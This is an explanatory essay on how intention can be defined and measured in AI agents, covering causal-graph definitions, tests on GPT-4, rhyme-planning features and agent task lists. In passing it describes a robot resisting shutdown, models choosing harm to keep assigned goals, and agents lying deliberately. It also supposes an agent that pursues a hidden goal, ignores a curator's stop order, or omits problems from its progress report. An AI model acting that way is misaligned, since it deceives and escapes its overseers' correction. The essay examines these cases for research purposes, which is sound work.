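Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the garage 4. The fire is then worth $10-4=6$, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were going to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. This is true even if he dislikes Alice and values the loss of her car at 1. The fire is then worth 7, and a guarantee that the car will be destroyed raises the value of doing nothing only to 1.

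Lawyers call this direct intent. They also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A man who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. The definition leaves out indirect intent, so a court might still hold Bob responsible for the car.

The same test separates Bratman's two bombers. If the children were certain to die anyway, Terror Bomber would not need to bomb, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the munitions plant. In van Hees and Roy's approach, the modeller has to choose a hypothetical event to add. This test avoids that choice because it always guarantees the outcome in question.

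In another example, a robot fetches coffee by getting beans, running the espresso machine, and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each of the three steps subtracts 1, so the whole plan has a utility of 7. Without the beans there would be no coffee, and the other two steps would leave the robot with −2. If the beans were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step and get 8, so it intends to get the beans. By the same calculation, it intends to run the machine and to resist being switched off. (The agents that Thornley proposes would not give up utility to avoid being switched off.) The robot doesn't intend the machine's noise, because it couldn't skip any step even if the noise were guaranteed.

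Ward and colleagues conclude that their definition satisfies means-end consistency, which requires an agent who intends an end to also intend the necessary steps towards it. Bratman's means-end coherence instead requires an agent to work out those steps, as a traveller who has settled on a flight must work out how to reach the airport. The coffee robot has already chosen its whole course of action, and the definition only sorts the results into means and side effects.

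### Several reasons and different circumstances

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Alice gives to charity because the gift helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth $12-5=7$. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. With two guaranteed, it would be worth 8, so she would not. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if guaranteed together, and that contains no smaller set that would also do so. Each benefit belongs to such a pair. The charity's newsletter, which Alice will also receive, belongs to no such set, because removing it from any set would make no difference to her choice.

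With these numbers, Alice intends any two of the benefits together but not all three, because any two are enough. Her intentions therefore don't agglomerate. This isn't a problem if they only explain why she gave, but it would be strange if they were plans, since she could easily plan to get all three. By contrast, one logic in *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) treats an intention as a partial solution to the problem of what to do. It preserves agglomeration but still lets an agent intend something without intending everything that follows from it.

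A second refinement deals with chance. A spy wants to send enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west, and signals accordingly. He intends them to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if they are in the west. If his signal doesn't arrive and a submarine happens to head for the mines anyway, he didn't intend that, because it would have happened whatever he signalled. The modeller therefore guarantees an outcome only in particular circumstances, and again looks for the smallest set of circumstances that is enough.

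This gives a sensible answer for the shopper who wanted two novels and knew that only one was in stock. If she buys whichever is there, she intends to get the longer novel in the case where the shop has it, and the shorter one in the other case. These match the two conditional intentions that made her plan coherent.

### Intentions in a causal graph

Ward and colleagues state the full definition in a structural causal influence model, a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, such as whether the car is destroyed, a decision node represents the agent's choice, and utility nodes represent what the agent values. Each node's value, except the decision node's, is a function of the values of the nodes that point to it and a random input. A *setting* assigns a value to every random input.

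The graph can represent the world as the agent believes it to be. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the graph of Louis's beliefs, the pedestrian and the uncle are separate nodes, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ another that it could have followed. Let $Y$ be a set of variables and $W$ the settings in which their outcomes are guaranteed. The agent intentionally causes those outcomes if

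$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\big]$$

and the inequality fails as soon as anything is removed from $Y$ or $W$. On the right, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but in the settings in $W$ the variables in $Y$ take the values that $\pi$ would have given them.

The result depends on which alternative the modeller picks. Suppose the shopper with two equally good bookstores walks to A. Going to B would be just as good even with no outcome guaranteed, so compared with B she intends nothing. Compared with going home, she intends to get the book she buys at A. If she had walked to B, she would have intended to get a book there. Unlike the weak reading of Davidson's all-out judgment, the definition therefore doesn't give her two conflicting intentions, but only because the modeller has already specified which shop she goes to.

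Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. For Bob, one path runs from the fire through the payment to his utility. Another arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but no path leads from the car to his utility unless he cares about the car. Even then, as the numbers above showed, he may not intend to destroy it. For any graph with such a path, there are some functions and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome, so the graph shows only which outcomes the agent could intend.

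Tom Everitt and colleagues had already found the same criterion for what they call an instrumental control incentive, which exists when controlling a variable would affect the utility of an agent with an optimal policy. Ward and colleagues conclude from this that intentions in their sense correspond to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. The incentive and the intention can still differ in a particular case, because the incentive concerns optimal policies in general, while the intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

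They also prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of it. Suppose a recommendation algorithm gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether this happens. The algorithm intends this outcome under an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, because it is the best possible one, but not under the new definition.

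### Fixing an outcome and watching what changes

Researchers usually can't inspect the beliefs and utilities of a trained neural network, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition. On this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone else guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses an optimal policy, whatever the researchers change in its environment, and follows its original policy over the alternative only when the original gives it strictly more utility. Without the second condition, a robot that could fetch beans without losing utility might keep fetching them after someone had supplied them, and the test would miss its intention.

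They first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route. By the behavioural test, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first didn't. A complete test would fix every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible. The result for the first agent therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

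They then tested the language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence that fixed an outcome and comparing its replies. They counted any difference in meaning as a change of policy.

| Request to GPT-4 | Fixed outcome | Change in GPT-4's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack | An ambulance is on its way | From "seek emergency help" to advice to chew an aspirin |
| Make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops trying |
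| Make the user say "banana" | The user says "apple" | None: it keeps trying |
| Translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing |

On this evidence, GPT-4 intended the first user to get medical help and the second to say "banana", but not "apple". In a further version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it. These are single demonstrations, without a count of how often GPT-4 would answer the same way, so they illustrate the test but provide little evidence of its reliability.

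The explosive example is a problem for the test, which implies that GPT-4 intended the user to know how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the subject from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. The intention might be real only if the second explanation is right.

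Either way, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A control prompt could address this by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user anything.

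Later studies have used other kinds of evidence. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used agents' written reflections to judge whether they deceived deliberately. In one condition, Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. But a written reflection may not be the reason an agent acts as it does. An experimenter could test whether the agents lied in order to win by guaranteeing them victory and checking whether they lied less.

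In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied conflicts in which a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare goals with each other and harms with each other, and used its answers to derive scales of goal importance and harm severity. Together, these explained over half the variation in choices held back for testing. A more important goal shifted the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was. This suggests that the goal was part of the model's reason for choosing harm. A more direct test in Ward's sense would guarantee the goal even if the model refused to do harm, then check whether it still chose the harm.

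Jaipersaud and Creager also show that a low rate of harmful actions can be misleading. When the model had to work through a simulated task, the rate was low mostly because many runs ended before the model had taken a harmful action or refused.

### A car that hits a pedestrian

After an accident, investigators can't ask a self-driving car what it intended. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure for agents that act in an MDP. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability that the car's policy leads to a collision, and let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy allowed in the comparison. The intention quotient is

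$$\rho=\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much difference the car could have made. The measure in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) is the probability that an agent will fulfil a desire from its current state. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success would score high even if every available policy gave it a chance between 0.85 and 0.95. Its intention quotient would be 0.5, and its scope of agency only 0.1.

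In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. Along the route to the collision, the quotient averaged 0.73, but the scope of agency averaged only 0.18, which was too low for a conclusion. The researchers therefore varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the truck until they had enough evidence or reached 100 scenarios. They required an average scope of at least 0.5, and took a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes how the team had programmed the three drivers they compared:

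| Driver | Scenarios | Quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The results match how the drivers were designed, but the test included only one driver of each kind. Cano Córdoba notes that a proper validation would compare the measure with people's judgments.

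The measure can score a side effect as if it were a means. If Bob can only burn his garage or do nothing, burning it maximises the chance that Alice's car is destroyed, so his quotient for destroying the car is 1. An investigator could correct this, but would have to think of a scenario in which the car is parked down the street and Bob could set fire to it separately. If he still burns only the garage, his quotient for the car falls to 0.

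The measure also ignores beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car intends to speed in slow areas according to the quotient, although it is trying to drive at the limit. He argues that the measure is still useful for assigning responsibility, because for other road users the fault is equivalent to deliberate speeding.

### What a commitment over time would add

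Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts and distinguish it from an intention for the future. Their models contain a single decision, though it can be the choice of a whole policy. In an appendix, they claim that the definition also captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy has committed its future decisions.

The toxin puzzle shows why this isn't enough. Ruth's best policy at midnight includes drinking the toxin, but if she can decide again in the afternoon, she does better not to drink it. In a model with one decision, she is assumed to carry out her policy, so every agent is represented as a resolute chooser. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work.

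Cano Córdoba defines commitment over a series of states. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the goal is still possible and not yet certain. This is too easy to satisfy. Any agent that reaches the goal meets the condition, because the final state can serve as the starting point, and the goal is already certain there. A longer minimum period would fix this, but an agent that stored nothing could still qualify. The program in the restaurant game would count as committed on an undisturbed walk, even though it would have turned round after a drift.

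To represent a commitment, the graph would need at least a second decision, a record of what the agent settled earlier, and an arrow from that record to the second decision. Researchers could then change only the record. Suppose the coffee robot can buy beans at two equally good shops and chooses the northern one in the morning. At noon, when the shops are still equally good, researchers erase the record. If the robot now picks each shop half the time, but nearly always goes north when the record is intact, its earlier decision was controlling its later one. A robot that always breaks ties in favour of the northern shop would go north with or without the record. For something closer to Bratman's intentions, the record would also have to stop the robot from considering plans that conflict with going to the northern shop.

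The coffee robot doesn't need such a record to satisfy Ward's definition. Even if it recalculates everything at each step, it intends to get the beans, because having them is part of its reason for acting as it does. This is close to Davidson's 1963 view that mentioning an intention only redescribes the action. The definition identifies which expected results explain a utility maximiser's choice, without adding a state of intention to the maximiser. A planning theorist can therefore accept it and still claim that people also have plans.

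Davidson also held that a reason must cause the action as well as make sense of it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and argues that agency requires causal evidence that an objective organises the model's behaviour. Even with such evidence, the objective may have come entirely from outside the model, as it did when researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies Ward's definition to the design of an algorithm, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. An investigator would then look for the intention in the designers' choices, whether or not the program has intentions of its own.

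## Language models that plan a rhyme and agents that keep a task list

Researchers could test whether the coffee robot was committed to the northern shop by erasing its record of the decision it made that morning. To run the same test on a language model, they would first need to know where the model could store such a record.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through many layers. In each layer, a token's activations can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

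To turn the model into an agent, developers have the program treat some of the output as commands, such as one to open a file, and add the results to the text, which is the model's context. The weights, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay fixed while the agent works. So whatever the agent carries from one step to the next must be in the context, in notes that it can read back into the context, or in the activations of earlier tokens, which the program caches to avoid recomputing them.

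*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" for a model's whole internal state before it produces a token, including cached activations and any retrieved memories. This is much broader than Bratman's use of the word. A model that is equally likely to answer "A" or "B" has such a state, but it hasn't settled on either answer.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have chosen each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there.

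To find out, the researchers used a second network to break the model's activations down into about 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed both features and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, considers this experiment the sharpest evidence of planning. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some plans or the model sometimes improvises.

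Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans a word only if its representation of that word has two effects. It must cause the model to write the word later, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that prepares for the word, which they call backward planning. Finding a future word in the model's activations isn't enough, because an observer could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though writing that series takes no planning. When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a representation of Austin may cause the last word, but the model would probably have written "is" anyway. The evidence of planning is stronger for the "rabbit" feature, because suppressing it also changed the words that led up to the rhyme.

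### Smaller models

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of backward planning, a model should continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an", the model must already be taking the noun into account. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. When they set the features for words like "accountant" to zero, the models wrote "an" less often where it was correct. Multiplying those features by five often corrected cases where a model had failed.

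The models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but it usually chose the rhyming word late. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for a different rhyme, the larger models used the new rhyme up to 40 per cent of the time.

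The words before the new rhyme had often changed too, but these changes didn't make it easier for the model to rhyme. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in each. The model found a rhyming word about equally often in both. In a small minority of couplets, however, they found more specific features, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

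A model that represents a rhyme sound but hasn't yet chosen a word may only be keeping track of a requirement set by the first line, although this looks a little like a partial plan.

Other researchers disagree about how large a model must be to plan a rhyme. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) changed activations at the end of the preceding line, which altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They tested 23 models and concluded that even models with a billion parameters plan. Jacopin tested four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. When he added the feature for a new word there and let the model write the whole line, the word came out as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme stayed the same. He then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from an almost identical poem with a different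 rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activations alone.

Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. If a model gets its rhyme from the last word of the first line, changing the activations at that word will affect the rhyme, but changing them at the line break may not. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that information about the rhyme is concentrated at both places, but emerges at the line break only as models get larger. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation. He searched for features by the words they make a model write, so he could have missed a plan that took another form.

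Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models develop special features for rhymes because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. The paper found no comparable groups of features for computer code or cooking, so the same method can't show whether models plan in those areas.

### Predicting a word and aiming at it

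In his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks whether states like the "rabbit" feature resemble intentions. He discusses the paper in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, and uses five marks of intention, some of them from Bratman.

| Mark | What it involves | How well the models do |
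|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state brings about what it represents | Some evidence |
| Distance in time | It can concern the next second or next year | Fairly well |
| Abstraction | It can be detailed or leave much open | Fairly well |
| Planning | It prompts the search for means and rules out conflicting options | Fairly well |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reopening | Worst |

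Williams applies the same marks to function vectors, which are patterns of activation that make a model carry out a kind of task. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", for example, a model will write "down". If researchers extract the pattern responsible for giving opposites and insert it while the model reads only the word "common", the model writes "rare". A function vector is therefore more abstract than a feature for one word. But Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that a vector taken from open-ended questions had almost nothing in common with one taken from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. A person who intends to give opposites has the same intention with either format.

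Directive function is difficult to assess because models learn by predicting text. Davidson's sailor had reasons to reef the mainsail that weren't evidence that she would do it. In a language model, the representation of a coming word might be nothing more than a prediction. Suppose a model gives the next noun a probability of 0.5 of being "accountant", 0.2 of being "auditor" and 0.3 of being "bookkeeper". The right probability for "an" is then

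$$P(\text{an})=0.5+0.2=0.7$$

A good predictor will write "an" most of the time without aiming at any of these nouns.

A model that was only predicting would behave differently after a slip from one that was aiming at a word. Three times in ten, the program will pick "a". A model that is only predicting should then continue with "bookkeeper", now the most likely word, whereas a speaker who had meant to say "accountant" would go back and correct the article. Similarly, people in the restaurant game who had been pushed off course by drift still went to their original restaurant. Hanna and Ameisen found that some smaller models write "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. But this is weak evidence that the models were aiming at that number, since the sum has only one right answer.

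Williams also raises a problem about where directive function comes from. On one view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals survive, which is why they have hearts today. During the first phase of training, a model only predicts the next token of text that people have already written. On this view, the "rabbit" feature would exist because it improved those predictions, and its influence on what the model writes would be a side effect.

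This objection is weaker for models that have also learned from their own output. In later training, the model writes answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. A feature could then survive because of what it led the model to write. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may also put more pressure on models to plan. A model that learns from existing text is given the correct "an" even if it predicted "a", so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

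*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method that classifies an internal state as an intention if it has the typical properties of an intention and not those of a belief or a desire. The "rabbit" feature may not fit any of these categories. Hanna and Ameisen report that such features seem to represent a word whether or not the model is planning to write it. The feature might therefore supply the content of a plan without being one, just as the word "rabbit" can appear in a forecast, a wish or a plan.

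### Whether the model has settled on a word

Williams thinks these states do worst on commitment, and the couplet gives some reason to agree. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at once, although the line could end with only one of them. If both were intentions, agglomeration would fail, as it did for the shopper with two equally good bookstores. The features look more like candidate endings than a decision to use either word.

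The activations at the line break depend only on the model's weights and the text up to that point. If the program deleted its cache, the model would compute them again from the same text, so they also don't record a decision in the way a note does. In this respect the model resembles the shopper who breaks ties by alphabetical order.

The earlier text doesn't determine which token the program will pick when several are likely. Once the program picks one, that token stays in the text and affects everything that follows. For example, after a model has written "starving", "rabbit" is a good ending and "habit" is a poor one, whatever the probabilities were at the line break.

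Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that picking tokens in this way is a choice. He argues that answers vary by chance, and that chance doesn't make a system the author of what it does. This seems right about the picking itself, just as the shopper's coin toss alone didn't commit her to a bookstore. Whether the model is committed depends on how far the tokens it has already written settle what it does later.

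Keshet would say that a model has no commitments even if it always keeps to its earlier text. He thinks an agent can have commitments only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself, whereas a thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. The agent must also be able to recognise its actions as its own and answer for them. He applies the same argument to models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the most common answer, because selecting an answer by its frequency doesn't involve endorsing it.

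These conditions are plausible for moral responsibility, which is Keshet's subject, but too demanding for a stable plan. Rosie, the repair robot, could keep to its plan to replace a tube without being morally responsible for anything. Keshet also says that models sample only when people use them, not during training. That is true of the first phase of training but not of the later phase, in which models learn from answers they have written themselves.

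### A grid with a useless key

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a less definite conclusion than Keshet. They argue that language models do represent the world. In one example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's output is stable enough to be best explained by the chatbot pursuing goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive.

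*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such dispositions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one step at a time through a grid towards a goal square, and could always see the whole grid. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

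The researchers then put a key in some of the grids. They ran about a hundred trials of each kind.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| The key has no door to open | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | – |

The model did very well when it needed the key, which is some evidence of means-end reasoning. The useless key distracted it when there was no door, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves there were towards the key. Where the two routes were equally short, the model seems to have taken the one with the key more often, though this wasn't a mistake. The small difference in success between the last two grids could be due to chance.

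Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. An agent with a firm intention to reach the goal square should have dismissed the key as soon as it saw there was no door. In a longer task, distractions like this could produce goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given.

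The researchers also looked for a plan inside the model. They trained a decoder, a small separate network, to predict the next ten moves from activations just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning about a move.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| The first five | 7.3% | Lower |

Guessing would get the first five moves right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the longer route to the next move. This shift would be unexpected if the model were following a plan for the whole journey.

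But by Hanna and Ameisen's standard, the decoder doesn't show that the model had a plan. Moves in an open grid are often predictable, and the activations might carry information that the model never used. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by altering the activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it gave its move. Changing single layers at the points where the decoder had found the plan had no effect. The model may therefore have been working out each move from the current grid, like the program in the restaurant game.

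The model had little use for a stored plan in this setup because it could see everything it needed at every step. The researchers chose the setup partly because language-model agents, including the most advanced ones, did badly when they could see only part of the grid, often going back over ground they had already covered. An agent that can't see where it has been needs some way to store what it has done and what it intends to do next.

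### A task list in the context

A written list is an obvious way for an agent to store its plan. Suppose a museum asks an agent to move its catalogue into a new database. The agent first writes a list: back up the old catalogue, convert the records, merge the duplicates, check the photographs. By the third hour, the agent's context also contains thousands of records, some error messages and a few remarks from the curator.

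Unlike the "rabbit" feature, the list can record something that the earlier text didn't determine. Another run of the agent might have merged the duplicates before converting the records. But the model's basic design gives a line of the list no more authority than a line of an error message. Any extra authority has to come from training or the developer's instructions.

One way to find out is to check whether the task list filters the options the agent considers. Suppose that, while converting records, the agent notices that many of the photographs are badly cropped. An agent built on Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design would check the idea of cropping them again against its plans and might discard it without weighing it up. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whatever it is considering, so the list can save effort only by shortening the reasoning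 that the agent writes out. The list is working as a filter if the agent leaves the photographs alone or adds them to the end of the list, rather than writing three pages comparing ways to crop them.

The developer could also put the filter outside the model, in a program that blocks any command unrelated to the task list unless it meets an override condition. The whole system would then have a filter even if the language model didn't. People do something similar when they let an assistant decline invitations that clash with their diary.

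Resistance to reopening matters more as the task gets longer. If the agent has a probability $q$ of abandoning its list for no good reason at each step, the probability that it is still following the list after $n$ steps is

$$(1-q)^n$$

After 200 steps, this probability is only about 13 per cent with $q=0.01$ and about 82 per cent with $q=0.001$. An agent that rereads its list every 20 steps and returns to it after a lapse could do much better with the same $q$, because no lapse would last long. So an agent may not need to be very resistant to distraction if it reliably goes back to its list.

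Researchers could use the method from the coffee robot to test whether the list controls the agent. Suppose it is equally good to convert the records by year or by donor, and the agent writes "by year" on its list. The researchers make two copies of the agent, then delete that line in one and change it to "by donor" in the other. They have to do this before the agent starts converting, because once half the years are finished, it has an ordinary reason to continue by year. If the original nearly always goes by year, the copy with the changed line nearly always goes by donor, and the copy without the line goes by either, then the line controls what the agent does.

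That result would still be compatible with the agent weighing the list afresh at each step as one more input, since even a slight consideration can settle a tie. The researchers could therefore make the other order gradually faster and note when the agent switches. An agent that simply compares the two orders will switch as soon as the other is worth the change. An agent with a stable intention will keep to its plan through small improvements, much as the players in the dot game would walk nearly an extra step for a dot that was already there. It should still reconsider when something important changes, for example if the curator says that some donors have withdrawn their records. An agent that ignored her would be holding to its plan more rigidly than Bratman recommends.

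The copy with the changed line also shows how a list differs from a human intention. A woman who finds a strange entry in her diary may remember that she didn't write it. The agent may have no other record to check the list against, so it could carry out a line someone else wrote as readily as one of its own.

### Plans that people can rely on and stop

A stable list would help the curator the way Bratman's traveller helped his spouse. If the agent will check the photographs on Thursday, she can ask the photographer to come in that day. She can also hand over the whole task without watching each step, because she knows roughly what the agent will do and can see its progress on the list. She would have to watch an agent much more closely if badly cropped photographs easily distracted it.

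But she can read only the plans the agent writes down. Williams mentions the worry that AI systems might have intentions that conflict with people's interests and don't show in their behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen similarly point out that a model that plans without putting the plan into words could work towards a secret goal while its written reasoning looked harmless. They found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the models' abilities improved with size. Much larger models are now in use, so this result is only partly reassuring.

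A model could also pursue a hidden goal without storing a plan for it. If training has given the model a tendency to pursue the goal, it can work out the next step afresh each time, as the program in the restaurant game did. The curator could then check the agent's notes carefully and still not find the goal.

Stability is also harmful when the plan turns out to be wrong. Suppose the curator learns at lunchtime that the new database loses accents in foreign names, and she tells the agent to stop. An agent that resists every reason to reopen its plan will carry on. In the study by Jaipersaud and Creager, the more important an assigned goal was, the more willing a language model was to do harm to keep it. An agent strongly committed to finishing might likewise treat the curator's message as an obstacle.

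The same agent could be hard to distract and easy to stop, because a developer can give it a high threshold for reconsidering its plan when it notices something interesting and no threshold when the curator objects. In Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, her objection would be an override condition, but the agent should obey it rather than just weigh it against the plan.

The agent would intend to finish the transfer unless the curator tells it to stop. This helps only if the agent doesn't try to influence whether the curator does so. Like Ferrero's Masetto, it could coherently try to prevent the condition from arising, for example by leaving the lost accents out of its progress report so that the curator has no reason to object. Even an agent of the kind Thornley proposes might do this, because the omission may not require it to give anything up.
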